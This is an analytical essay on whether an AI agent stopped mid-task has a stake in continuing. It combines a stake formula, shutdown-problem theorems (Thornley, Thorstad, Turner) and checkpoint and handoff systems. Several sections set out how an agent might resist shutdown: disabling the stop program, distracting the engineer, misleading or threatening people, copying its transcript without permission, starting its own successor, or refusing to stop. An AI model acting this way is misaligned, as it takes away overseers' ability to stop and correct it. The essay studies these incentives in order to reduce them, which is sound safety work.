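Hospitals hand over unfinished work at every change of shift. The incoming doctor is qualified but may never have met the patients, and the outgoing doctor has a few minutes to explain each case. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested whether a fixed structure helps. Nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada trained their junior doctors to cover five points, abbreviated as I-PASS:

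- illness severity;
- a patient summary;
- an action list;
- situation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might go wrong and what to do then;
- synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the case so that the outgoing one can correct it.

The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from six months before the training and six months after it, at the same time of year. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the improvement did not come from healthier patients. Spoken handoffs took no longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

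The study had no control group of untrained hospitals, and the staff who collected the data knew which period they were in, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six. The programme also combined the five points with workshops, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell which part reduced errors.

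The result both supports and weakens the handoff reply. Ordinary handoffs between competent people were losing important information, but the hospitals recovered some of it with little extra time. We can't tell from the study how much was still lost, because it didn't compare patients whose doctor changed with patients whose doctor stayed. The outgoing doctor can also still be reached by telephone and will probably be back the next day. A company that stops the repair agent at six could provide something similar by first letting the successor restate the plan to the agent and ask it questions.

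### Where the comparison holds

A fresh copy of an agent that has to find the date module again uses the company's time and computing, much as a newcomer's slow first months cost an employer money. The size of the loss may be very different, though. The workers in the German study had been with their firms for about nine years on average, while Goedecke describes agents coming to understand a codebase in minutes. W3 can therefore be true of an agent even if the loss is small.

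The comparison also holds for knowledge of failed attempts, though the agent may be worse off here than a human newcomer. The files show only the third design for the date module, not the two that were tried before it. A new programmer with a different background might never think of those two fixes. A fresh copy of the agent has the same weights as the instance that tried them, so it will presumably think of them early and may spend hours rediscovering that they break other things. A few sentences about the failed attempts would prevent this, so they are among the easiest parts of working state to pass on, and leaving them out wastes more time than leaving out most other parts.

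### Where it breaks

An employer who wants a worker's specific knowledge has to keep the worker, because nobody can duplicate a person. The company can give the repair agent's transcript to several successors. A successor with the same weights would also recompute whatever the original had learned from the transcript without putting it into words. Naur's theory was "inextricably bound to human beings", and the compiler's later owners could not bring back group A. The company, by contrast, could start a new copy from the saved transcript years later and ask why the agent chose the third design, as long as the provider still offered the model.

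Naur's argument against documentation therefore applies to only some handoffs. A successor that receives only notes, or a different model that reads the full transcript, is roughly in group B's position. It may have all the relevant facts and still miss which ones matter. A successor with the same weights and the complete transcript is much closer to group A. Almost all the human evidence comes from handoffs like group B's, since people have no equivalent of the other kind. That evidence supports W3 for an instance that vanishes or leaves a poor record, but gives no reason to expect a loss after a complete transfer.

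The comparison also breaks down over who benefits when knowledge is scarce. The programmer earns €4,000 of her yearly pay because she knows things that a newcomer doesn't. If she wrote them all down and the newcomer learned them, her employer could pay her €50,000 and lose nothing if she left. She therefore has a reason to keep some of her knowledge to herself, and managers sometimes go further and arrange the work so that it depends on them. The repair agent draws no wage. As long as its only aim is a working codebase, it gains nothing from being the only one that knows about the date module, and the codebase is more likely to keep working if every possible successor knows too.

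In Becker's example, the programmer's stake is the €4,000 a year she would lose by leaving, and the employer's €6,000 is not her concern. The agent's stake corresponds to the whole €10,000 difference in output, however the two sides would have divided it, because its goal is the work itself. For the same reason, its stake is easy to reduce. The programmer would still want her €4,000 after teaching her replacement everything she knows, but each thing the repair agent's successor learns from it reduces the loss to its goal at six o'clock.

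## How to measure an instance's stake in continuing

Several things can set back the repair agent's goal at six o'clock. The successor might lack the date diagnosis and fail, it might succeed but take two extra days, or the company might never start a successor. A formula puts these losses on one scale so we can calculate how much of the total a handoff removes.

### The formula

Set the value of a fully repaired codebase at 1 and the value of an unfinished one at 0. Four numbers describe the situation just before the engineer stops the instance:

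- a is the chance that the instance finishes the repairs if she leaves it alone.
- r is the chance that anyone resumes the repairs after she stops it.
- b is the chance that the successor then finishes them.
- k is the cost of delay and relearning. A k of 0.05 sets the goal back as much as a drop of 5 percentage points in the chance of finishing.

If the engineer leaves the instance alone, the expected value is a. If she stops it, the expected value is r(b − k), since a successor can neither finish the job nor run up costs unless someone starts it. The stake S is the difference:

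S = a − r(b − k)

Adding and subtracting ra splits this into three parts:

S = (1 − r)a + r(a − b) + rk

The cancellation term, (1 − r)a, is the loss from the chance that nobody resumes the work. The lost-state term, r(a − b), is the loss from a successor being less likely to finish than the original. The restart term, rk, is the cost of getting the successor up to speed. W3, the premise that the goal fares worse if the instance ends, means that S is positive. H2, the premise that a successor with the saved state serves the goal equally well, means that b equals a and k is zero.

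The formula gives unfinished work no value, but a codebase with half its tests passing is presumably worth something. If the unfinished work is worth p, the stake becomes (1 − p)(a − rb) + rk. With p at 0.5, the losses from cancellation and lost state are halved, while the restart term, rk, stays the same. The examples below use p = 0.

The four numbers can be the true chances or the agent's estimates of them. The true chances give the potential loss to the goal, while the agent's estimates matter for predicting its behaviour. An agent that is overconfident in its own diagnosis will overestimate *a* and see a larger stake than it has.

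### Four cases

In each row of the table, the instance has a 90% chance of finishing if left alone (a = 0.9).

| Case | r | b | k | Cancellation term | Lost-state term | Restart term | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect handoff | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lossy handoff | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Cancellation | 0 | any | any | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Better successor | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

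In the perfect handoff, the successor gets the full transcript and the sandbox, so the handoff does not set back the goal. In the lossy handoff, the successor might get only a page of notes, and two thirds of the stake comes from the lower chance of finishing. These values are illustrative; the section on summaries and notes gives measured ones. In a cancellation, r is zero and multiplies both b and k, so the stake is 0.9 however good the record is.

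The better successor might be a newer model, or a fresh copy that starts without the original's wrong diagnosis. The instance then has a reason, given its goal, to welcome its replacement. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes training this attitude into AI systems by rewarding them for helping with their own shutdown and supporting their successors, so that shutdown becomes the best outcome whenever a better successor exists. An agent that cares only about getting the task done would already rank the outcomes this way without that reward.

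Real cases are usually mixed. If the handoff would be perfect but there is a 10% chance that the company drops the job, r is 0.9 and the stake is 0.09, all of it from the cancellation term. Raising r by 0.1 is worth 0.1 × (b − k) to the goal, and raising b by 0.1 is worth 0.1 × r. Good notes therefore make resuming the work more important, but they help little if nobody is likely to resume it.

The other two kinds of interruption also fit the formula. In a pause, r is close to 1 and b equals a, so the stake is about k, the loss caused by the delay. In a correction, nobody resumes the original task, so r is zero for the original goal.

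### From a stake to resistance

An agent with a stake in continuing may still not resist interruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if staying in operation has the higher expected value, a system can resist only if some available action would affect the interruption.

Suppose the repair agent could try to disable the program that will stop it at six. The attempt would succeed with probability q and would cost the goal c whether or not it worked. The attempt pays only if

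q × S > c

With q at 0.5, the left side is 0.075 for the lossy handoff and 0.45 for the cancellation. If c is 0.1, the agent has reason to resist the cancellation but not the handoff. The term c covers the time spent on the attempt and the chance that the engineer notices, stops trusting the agent's repairs and throws them away. If the agent also cares about doing as she asks, disobeying her raises c. If the program runs on a machine the agent can't reach, q is zero and even a large stake gives the agent no reason to try.

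Some evidence suggests that agents' resistance depends partly on S. When Zhang and colleagues made the work in the SurvAIval scenarios less likely to fail without the agent, cases of self-preservation in which agents cited the task fell by about half.

### Thornley's theorem: when resistance is free

If an agent loses nothing by resisting, even a tiny stake makes resisting worthwhile. Thornley (2024) proved a general version of this in *The shutdown problem*. In Thornley's setting, an agent has a shutdown button that people may press. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability g. It can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause one, which raises the probability to h. These choices affect only the chance of a press. They use no time or resources, and they don't change what follows if the button is pressed or if it isn't.

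The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to influence the button.
- Shifting probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
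- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X rather than Y.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent or cause the button press, depending on which outcome it prefers.

The lossy handoff can serve as an example, since an agent's preferences about being stopped can take into account what a successor would do. Being stopped is worth 0.75 to the goal (b − k), and continuing is worth 0.9. Suppose the engineer has a 90% chance of remembering to press the button, and the agent could lower this to 50% by distracting her.

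- Leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.765.
- Preventing the press is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.825.

The gain is (g − f) × S = 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. The agent loses nothing by making the attempt, so it will do so for any gain above zero. Thornley assumes that an agent never picks an option it likes less than another available one, so a stake of 0.001 leads to the same choice as a stake of 0.9. A handoff that cuts the stake from 0.9 to 0.15 would therefore not change what this agent does.

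An agent has no preference about continuing only if its stake is exactly zero, and Thornley's second theorem suggests that such ties are rare. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of equal length, and has transitive preferences with no gaps in its rankings, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs. A repair agent that puts its own chance of success at 0.9 and its successor's at 0.89 has a stake of 0.01, so it still prefers to continue even if the handoff was excellent by practical standards.

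In practice, an agent usually has to give something up to resist shutdown. Thornley's third theorem shows that patient agents will accept a loss now to prevent or cause a shutdown later. If the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will also give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will give up more, and since long tasks require patience, Thornley sees a trade-off between how useful an agent is and how easily people can shut it down.

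A handoff weakens this third result much more than it weakens the original theorem. Thornley represents each run as a list of how well the agent achieves its goal at each step, and the list ends at shutdown. The theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent between runs with the same list and the same moment of shutdown. But if two runs are identical until six o'clock and a successor finishes the repairs in only one of them, an agent that cares about the codebase would not be indifferent between them. If a successor to the fact-finding agent would discover 90 facts at the second step, the agent would have to give up 50 facts to gain only 11 by resisting. In general, an agent that decides according to its stake will sacrifice at most q × S, so reducing the stake reduces what it will sacrifice.

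Developers could also try to deter resistance by training agents to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance. An agent could also mislead people, make threats, build a decoy button or enlist other agents, and nobody can currently check whether a trained dislike covers all of these or is strong enough. A good handoff reduces the agent's stake, so a weaker dislike can outweigh it. But the handoff does little to prevent methods that the dislike doesn't cover, because the agent may have almost no reason to avoid them.

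### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the six conditions as a description of some agents but objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thornley's agent compares being on with being off without anyone having asked it to shut down. Thorstad's analogy is a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when asked, because the request changes its preference.

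According to Thorstad, adding a request changes two things, one of which is what the agent believes. People who want to stop the agent may have seen a problem that it missed, so it should lower its estimate of how well things will go if it continues. Suppose the engineer's message leads the repair agent to lower a from 0.9 to 0.7, while its estimates for the lossy handoff stay the same. Its stake falls from 0.15 to −0.05, which gives it a reason to step aside.

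How much the agent should revise its estimates after a request depends on why the engineer made it. If she has found that the third design corrupts invoices, the agent should revise them a lot, though a successor that inherits the same transcript may repeat the mistake, and then b falls too. If she is only moving jobs to cheaper servers, her request is hardly any evidence about the repairs. Thorstad mainly discusses agents whose actions would lead to a catastrophe, where an urgent request to stop is strong evidence. A request to stop for a routine replacement is weak evidence, so the size of the stake depends mostly on the handoff.

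The request also becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about people's wishes will prefer a history in which it was asked to stop and complied to one in which it was asked and interfered with the button, even if interfering took no time or resources. The theorem applies only to agents that don't care whether they have tried to influence the button, so it doesn't apply to this one. Thorstad concedes that an agent with little concern for human preferences would not be affected, but argues that anyone who expects such agents has to give reasons.

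This objection is convincing about the theorem's scope. Companies train their agents to follow instructions, so resisting probably does normally conflict with something else the agent values. But a large enough stake could outweigh that, and Thorstad doesn't show that the stake is zero. The repair agent may have a stake of 0.15 and still comply because it gives more weight to the engineer's wishes, but it might not comply if its stake were 0.9.

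Thorstad also criticises a remedy that grew out of Thornley's work. Cullen and colleagues train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so they have no reason to prefer a longer run to a shorter one. In a simple grid game that Thorstad describes, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. An agent trained by Cullen and colleagues' method chooses at random between the short run and the long one, and so collects fewer coins on average. The loss has no upper limit, because the longer run could offer any number of extra coins.

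A handoff avoids this loss because it leaves the agent's preferences alone and changes what happens after the agent stops. But the training is meant to make agents neutral about every shutdown, including a cancellation, while a handoff removes the stake only when a successor does the job just as well.

### When shutdown ends every other outcome

The formula requires knowing the agent's goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead asked what agents would do about shutdown under most possible goals. In their model, the world has a limited number of possible states, each with a reward, and the agent moves between them by acting. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

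Suppose an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can settle permanently in any of three states, one of which is shutdown. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 3, 2 and 1 among these states. Only two give shutdown the highest reward, so in the other four the best policy is to avoid it. With ten states and ten different rewards, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the arrangements.

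Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For any set of rewards assigned to states, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least as many arrangements of those rewards as ending up in shutdown. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, in which a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state and cannot leave it. Most reward functions look nothing like the game's real score, but staying alive still tends to be optimal under them, because a living player can reach many more states.

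The result covers agents that act optimally in a limited, fully visible world. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems rarely act optimally and that most real tasks are only partly visible, so they don't claim to have proved that advanced AI will seek power.

The argument depends on shutdown cutting off all other outcomes, as it does for Pac-Man. For the repair agent, the relevant outcomes are states of the codebase, which can keep changing after the instance stops. If a successor with the same goal and the full record takes over, it can bring about every state that the original could have. Stopping then leaves as many outcomes open as continuing does, so counting outcomes gives no reason to avoid stopping. A successor with poor notes might be unable to reach some of those states.

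The successor's goal matters as much as its record. If a correction changes that goal, the repairs that would have served the original one are as unreachable as the rest of the maze is for a dead Pac-Man. After a cancellation, nobody changes the codebase, so the original result applies directly.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) tests the same assumption with a thought experiment. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Turner and colleagues could accept this, in which case developers have an easy way to make agents retire. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as a form of shutdown, but then the number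 of states an agent can reach is little help in predicting what it will do.

A handoff also allows many possible outcomes after the agent stops, but it doesn't face the same dilemma. An agent that wants a working codebase gains nothing if sheep are counted after it stops, however many ways there are to count them, whereas it gains if a successor repairs the code. The value of what follows removes its reason to avoid stopping, regardless of how many outcomes are possible.

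Thorstad objects more broadly that we can't infer much about an agent from what holds for most rearrangements of its values. The values of someone who would help an old lady across the street could be rearranged to favour robbing her, but that doesn't make the person likely to rob her. When we know an agent's task, we can estimate a, r, b and k for the goal it has, without counting possible goals.

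### How a handoff moves the incentive

The formula gives the size of a stake but not what the agent would try to control because of it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding this out. It uses a diagram with one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility (how well it achieves its objective) and others for the facts that connect them. Arrows run from causes to effects.

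Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a fact X if controlling X is a means to higher utility. The test is to imagine that the agent could change X while every other effect of its decision stayed the same. The agent has the incentive if that would change its expected utility under every optimal policy. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

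Everitt and colleagues' main example is a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the program has an incentive to change opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't affect the reward, so the program has no incentive to do it. It still has an incentive to show posts that the user would have liked anyway, because those raise the predicted clicks.

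We can analyse the repair agent in the same way. With no successor, the diagram contains this path:

agent's decision → instance runs after six → tests pass

Suppose the agent can influence whether it keeps running. If only that changes, from running to stopped, the expected value falls from 0.9 to 0, so the agent has an incentive to control it. Now suppose a perfect handoff is certain whenever the instance stops. The expected value is then 0.9 either way, so the arrow from "instance runs after six" to "tests pass" disappears and the agent no longer has that incentive.

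If the handoff isn't certain and the agent can affect whether it happens, the diagram has a different path:

agent's decision → handoff takes place → tests pass

The agent now has an incentive to make sure the handoff happens. If it is certain to be stopped and the handoff would be perfect, raising r from 0.9 to 1 is worth 0.09 to its goal. It could do this by writing clear notes, committing its half-finished edits and reminding the engineer that the session log exists, all of which she would probably welcome. But it could also copy the transcript somewhere it has no permission to store it, start a successor of its own, or refuse to stop until someone confirms the handoff. Until the handoff is certain, it also still has some incentive to keep running, in case nobody takes over.

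Everitt and colleagues note that their diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is, and that drawing one requires already knowing the causes and effects. The stake formula measures that strength. In this example, the incentive to stay running is at most 0.09 when there is a successor, compared with 0.9 when there isn't.

The company can also remove the agent's incentive to control the handoff by making the handoff independent of what the agent does. If the harness automatically saves the full record and starts a successor, the agent's decisions can't affect the tests through the handoff. But if the agent has to write its own notes and persuade someone to use them, its goal still gives it a reason to influence what people do after six o'clock.

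## Checkpoints: saving and restoring the full state

The repair agent's successor could best continue the work if it received everything the original had, including the transcript, the files and the test run in progress. Engineers already build systems that save and reload all of this, mostly because servers crash and cheap rented ones can disappear at short notice. They have also measured how close a restored agent comes to one that was never stopped.

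### Saving and resuming, step by step

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes Inspect, a program for testing AI models on tasks that can last for days. AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes how Inspect saves an agent's progress and recovers it after a crash:

1. Inspect waits until the agent has finished its current turn. It never interrupts a running command, so a ten-minute test run can delay a checkpoint by ten minutes.
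2. It stores the transcript, along with records such as the history of any compaction.
3. It copies chosen folders out of the sandbox. By default, it copies only what has changed since the last checkpoint.
4. It writes a small file that marks the checkpoint as complete. If a crash comes before this, Inspect discards the fragments and uses the previous checkpoint.
5. After a crash, it starts a fresh sandbox, puts the saved folders back and reloads the transcript.
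6. The model reads the transcript, which rebuilds its attention cache, and chooses its next action.

Inspect doesn't save running programs, so the repair agent would have to restart its tests. Other systems also copy the memory of running programs before marking the checkpoint complete.

The saved files and programs have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only the files are restored, a running program may rely on contents that no longer exist, and if only the program is restored, it resumes work on files that have since changed. The DeltaBox system pauses the agent while it saves both. To restore them, it switches the files first and then lets the program continue. The program resumes at the next instruction, with nothing in its memory to indicate that a restore took place.

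### Saving the conversation or the whole sandbox

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies most of the harness. According to Guo and colleagues, framework checkpoints save the conversation, intermediate results and progress through the workflow, but only part of the sandbox, if any.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this omission matters. They collected tasks that agents had solved without any failure. The tasks were command-line jobs, such as system administration, and bug fixes in existing software. They crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each task, restored different parts of the state, and replayed the rest of the agent's recorded actions. The table gives the share of tasks that still succeeded.

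| What the recovery restored | Command-line tasks, Claude Code | Command-line tasks, iFlow | Bug fixes, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Transcript and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Transcript, files and running programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The command-line tasks often depended on a program that had to keep running in the background, but the bug fixes rarely did, and their success depended mainly on the final code. The repair agent's job is more like the bug fixes, so apart from the test run, saving its transcript and files would probably be enough to restore its state.

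Unlike a replay of recorded actions, a live model can adapt to a damaged sandbox. Wu and colleagues compared the two in a smaller test on 50 command-line tasks. With only the transcript restored, the live model solved 28% of the tasks and the replay solved 6%. With the files restored too, the live model solved 34% and the replay solved 48%. They suggest that the live model sometimes detected that something was missing and made matters worse by trying to fix it.

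Starting from scratch solved all 50 tasks, although it took the live model about one and a half times as long as a run without a crash. A transcript without its sandbox was therefore worse than no transcript, presumably because it described installed software and running servers that no longer existed. Starting over was easy here because the agent had already solved every task once and most took only minutes, but it would take much longer after two days of repairs. Still, the result is a good reason for the engineer to hand over the sandbox with the transcript.

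### How long a full snapshot takes

Saving a whole sandbox used to be slow because systems copied all of it each time. Dong and colleagues found that a typical step in their tests changed only 12% of a program's memory and about 0.005% of the files, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the layer that holds the latest edits and puts a new, empty layer on top. For memory, it makes a frozen duplicate of the running program, which shares the original's memory until one of them changes it. It also writes a copy to disk in the background, in case it later has to discard the duplicate to free memory.

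They compared this with two services that save an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and with the cruder method of copying the files and then repeating every earlier action.

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, repeat all actions | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
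| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s, or 0.009 s without the frozen duplicate |

DeltaBox does its saving while the agent is waiting for the model's next output, so the agent loses no time.

Wu and colleagues' system, Crab, saves time by skipping unnecessary checkpoints. It monitors what each action does to the sandbox. Between 70% and 87% of turns changed nothing that a later recovery would need. Half of Crab's checkpoints took 0.1 seconds or less, and 99% took about a second or less. Even with one crash per task, agents finished within 1.9% of the time they would have needed without crashes or checkpoints.

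One of their tests resembles the engineer's six o'clock deadline. With 60 seconds' notice before the agent's server became unavailable, Crab moved the sandbox to another machine. Saving and restoring took a median of 0.71 seconds in total, plus the wait for the new machine, so the notice was more than enough.

Guo and colleagues found that their system, Planarian, increased the total time of command-line tasks by about 1% and of software-building tasks by less than 3%, while full snapshots after every action increased them by 20% and 59%. Saving takes longer when there is more memory to save or when programs compete for the same disk. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, saving 64 programs at once, each with 1 GB of memory, took 47 seconds, which is still short compared with two days' work.

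### When it is safe to delete the original sandbox

An agent that is waiting for a reply can tie up memory that other agents need. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, describe a system that deletes such an agent's sandbox and rebuilds it later from saved files. It doesn't save running programs, so it requires four conditions:

- The harness keeps the agent's progress and conversation outside the sandbox.
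- Later actions don't depend on anything that is still running, such as a background program, an open connection or a command-line session.
- Every lasting change that later actions need is in a designated folder.
- The current action has ended, along with every program it started, and the harness has recorded the result.

TenonAgent first blocks new actions and checks these conditions. It then copies the designated folders to permanent storage and saves a record of how to rebuild the sandbox. It deletes nothing until both steps are done. If a check or a copy fails, it keeps the sandbox. If rebuilding fails later, the old sandbox is already gone, so TenonAgent tries again from the saved record and doesn't let the agent continue with part of its state missing.

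At half past five, the repair agent doesn't meet these conditions, because its tests are still running. The engineer could let them finish before she stops the agent, or the successor could run them again. The condition about folders is easy to break by accident. Inspect, for example, saves only the sandbox user's home folder by default, so software the agent installed elsewhere would be missing after a restore.

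A snapshot that includes running programs removes the need for the conditions about background programs and designated folders. But DeltaBox, Crab and Planarian still wait for the current action to end before they save.

### Frameworks that resume incorrectly

Complete state is of little use if the software that loads it doesn't continue properly. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, checked this for five agent frameworks. The main tests used short programs with no language model, in which each step had an effect that should happen only once, such as a payment. A counter outside the framework recorded how often it happened. No two frameworks behaved alike:

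- LangGraph repeated a finished step after a crash, although it had already saved the step's result and its documentation says that it won't rerun successful steps. When a run stopped to wait for a person's approval, it resumed without repeating anything.
- CrewAI also repeated a finished step, contrary to its documentation. Its own records showed the correct total, because it had rebuilt them from the starting values. If the step had charged a credit card, the customer would have paid twice and the framework's records would have looked normal.
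- pydantic-graph could resume after a crash between two steps, but after a crash in the middle of a step it could not load the file it had saved.
- AutoGen AgentChat loaded the same saved state twice without repeating the effect, and it rejected damaged state with an error message.
- LlamaIndex Workflows repeated the start of a step with one of its two methods for pausing, as its documentation warns, and not with the other.

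LangGraph also had trouble with approvals. When 16 processes resumed at the same moment from a single human approval, the approved action happened 16 times, in all ten trials on each of two databases. In a handoff, if the engineer started a successor and an automatic restart also revived the original, both might act on the same approval. In another test, a person answered an approval request and then went back to give a different answer. LangGraph kept using the first answer, including in all 80 runs with live Claude models.

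Khan tested particular versions from mid-2026, and these are software faults, not limits on what checkpoints can do. Khan also wrote a LangGraph add-on that lets only one process use an approval. But a developer can't assume that a framework with a "resume" function will resume correctly.

### Emails, payments and people

Once the repair agent has sent an email, restoring its sandbox doesn't unsend it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) compares several kinds of checkpoint and concludes that even those covering files, memory and running programs can't restore outside services or undo lasting effects. A restored login may have expired. The colleague who offered at three o'clock to explain the old date format may have gone home. In Pan and colleagues' simulated marketplace, competitors and suppliers don't wait for the agent, so a price that made sense at the last checkpoint may no longer make sense.

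Most of this gives the original no advantage over a successor. If the successor starts from the latest checkpoint, the email should remain sent, and the transcript includes it. If the colleague leaves at six, the original couldn't have asked her anything at seven either. Waiting harms the goal when an opportunity passes or a login expires, but pausing the original for the same length of time would do the same harm.

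Older checkpoints are more dangerous, because the agent may repeat something it has already done. In a simple example from Wu and colleagues, one action writes "a" to a file and the next adds "b", so the file contains "ab". If the system then crashes and restores the latest file but a version of the agent from before it added "b", the agent adds "b" again and the file contains "abb". Crab prevents this by saving the model's outputs and feeding them back to the restored agent, without carrying out the actions again, until the agent has caught up with the files.

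Restoring the files and the agent to the same moment doesn't help when the effect is outside the sandbox. If the engineer restored everything to three o'clock, the repair agent would have no record of the question it sent its colleague at five past three, and would probably send it again. Repeating a payment would be more serious than repeating a message. The outside service may not recognise the duplicate, because the new request can have a different identification number and time.

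*ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a separate log of irreversible actions. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded reply and the action is not repeated. If it differs in substance, such as in the recipient of a payment, the system blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the work.

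Planarian instead tries to undo outside changes. Its prototype works with databases. Before the agent changes a row, Planarian saves the old values, and a rollback restores them in reverse order. This added about 3% to the time for 50 database tasks. Planarian assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, and it rejects any request that it can't undo, so an agent whose job includes sending emails could not work with it.

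Planarian also differs from DeltaBox in that it leaves the transcript as it is when it returns the sandbox and the database to an earlier state. It adds a note about the rollback and what happened after that point last time. The agent therefore keeps its record of failed attempts. In a Mario game, an agent that could go back in this way scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. With this method, the repair agent would get back the code from before a failed date fix and still know that the fix had failed.

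### How much work a crash destroys

If a crash comes without warning, the agent loses whatever it has done since the last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss but take up time themselves. Suppose a checkpoint takes C seconds, the harness makes one every T seconds, and crashes come at random, once every M seconds on average. Saving then uses a fraction C/T of the time. A crash comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 seconds of work, which is a fraction T/(2M) of the time. The total cost is

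C/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM)

John W. Young published this approximation in 1974. It works when C is much smaller than M, and it leaves out the time the restore takes.

With one crash a day, M is 86,400 seconds. If a checkpoint takes 10 seconds, the best interval is about 22 minutes, and an average crash destroys about 11 minutes of work, less than half a percent of the repair agent's two days. If a checkpoint takes 10 milliseconds, about as long as DeltaBox takes, the best interval is about 42 seconds and the average loss is about 20 seconds. Making checkpoints 1,000 times faster reduces the loss by a factor of only about 32, because the best interval grows with the square root of the checkpoint time.

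In practice, the loss can be larger or smaller than this. A harness that waits for the current action to finish before saving can't save during a long test run, so a crash at the end of a ten-minute run would lose all ten minutes of work. Crab saves after every action that changes something and doesn't let the agent start its next action until the checkpoint is complete, so a crash loses at most the action in progress.

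Young's formula applies to unpredictable interruptions. The engineer announced the six o'clock interruption in advance, so the harness can save a checkpoint just before it and leave almost nothing unsaved.

### What exact restoration does to the stake

If a checkpoint is made just before the interruption and restored exactly, the next instance has the same weights, transcript, files and running programs as the original. It therefore has the same chance of finishing the task, so b equals a in the stake formula and the lost-state term, r(a − b), is zero.

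After an overnight shutdown, the harness has to load everything from disk and the model has to reread the transcript, but most people would still say that the same instance has resumed. Replacing the agent with an identical copy involves the same steps and the same data, so the repairs go equally well either way. If an agent accepts an overnight pause because it does so little harm to its goal, that goal gives it no additional reason to object to being replaced in this way.

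Khan's tests show that restores can fail. If one restore in 20 left the agent unable to continue, a 90% chance of finishing would fall to 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, and the lost-state term would be 0.045. A pause that relies on the same software carries the same risk. The engineer could remove most of this risk by loading the checkpoint into a second sandbox, with outside actions blocked, and checking that it works before she stops the original.

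The restart term, rk, becomes small but not zero. Loading the sandbox takes seconds at most in the systems above, while rereading a long transcript and getting a new login may take a few minutes. The cancellation term, (1 − r)a, doesn't change.

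## Handoff by summary or notes: what is lost

An exact snapshot is useful only to a successor that can read it. The repair agent's transcript runs to several hundred thousand words, and models differ widely in how much they can read at once. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at about 150,000 words for Claude Opus 4.5 and 790,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

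Even a transcript that fits in the context window is expensive to work with. Belcak and colleagues measured three open models and found that each new token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much on a server set up for 256,000-token contexts as on one set up for 16,000. Models also tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context fills up, Anthropic reports in an account of its harness for building whole applications. Most long jobs therefore continue from a shortened record, whether or not anyone replaces the agent.

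### Compaction and fresh starts

Anthropic distinguishes compaction, after which the same agent carries on, from a context reset. In a reset, the harness clears the entire conversation and starts a new agent, which receives a written handoff with the state of the work and the next steps.

The handoff can consist of several files. The conference site AI Engineer (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic harness in which the first agent turned a request, such as one for a copy of the chat program Slack, into a feature list, a progress file, a version history, a start-up script and flags showing which features passed their tests. Anthropic's documentation also describes a milder method: the harness deletes old tool results that the agent could fetch again but keeps a record that the agent requested them.

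Compaction is more like a reset than the phrase "the same agent" suggests, because the original instance loses whatever the summary leaves out, just as it loses reasoning that a service deletes.

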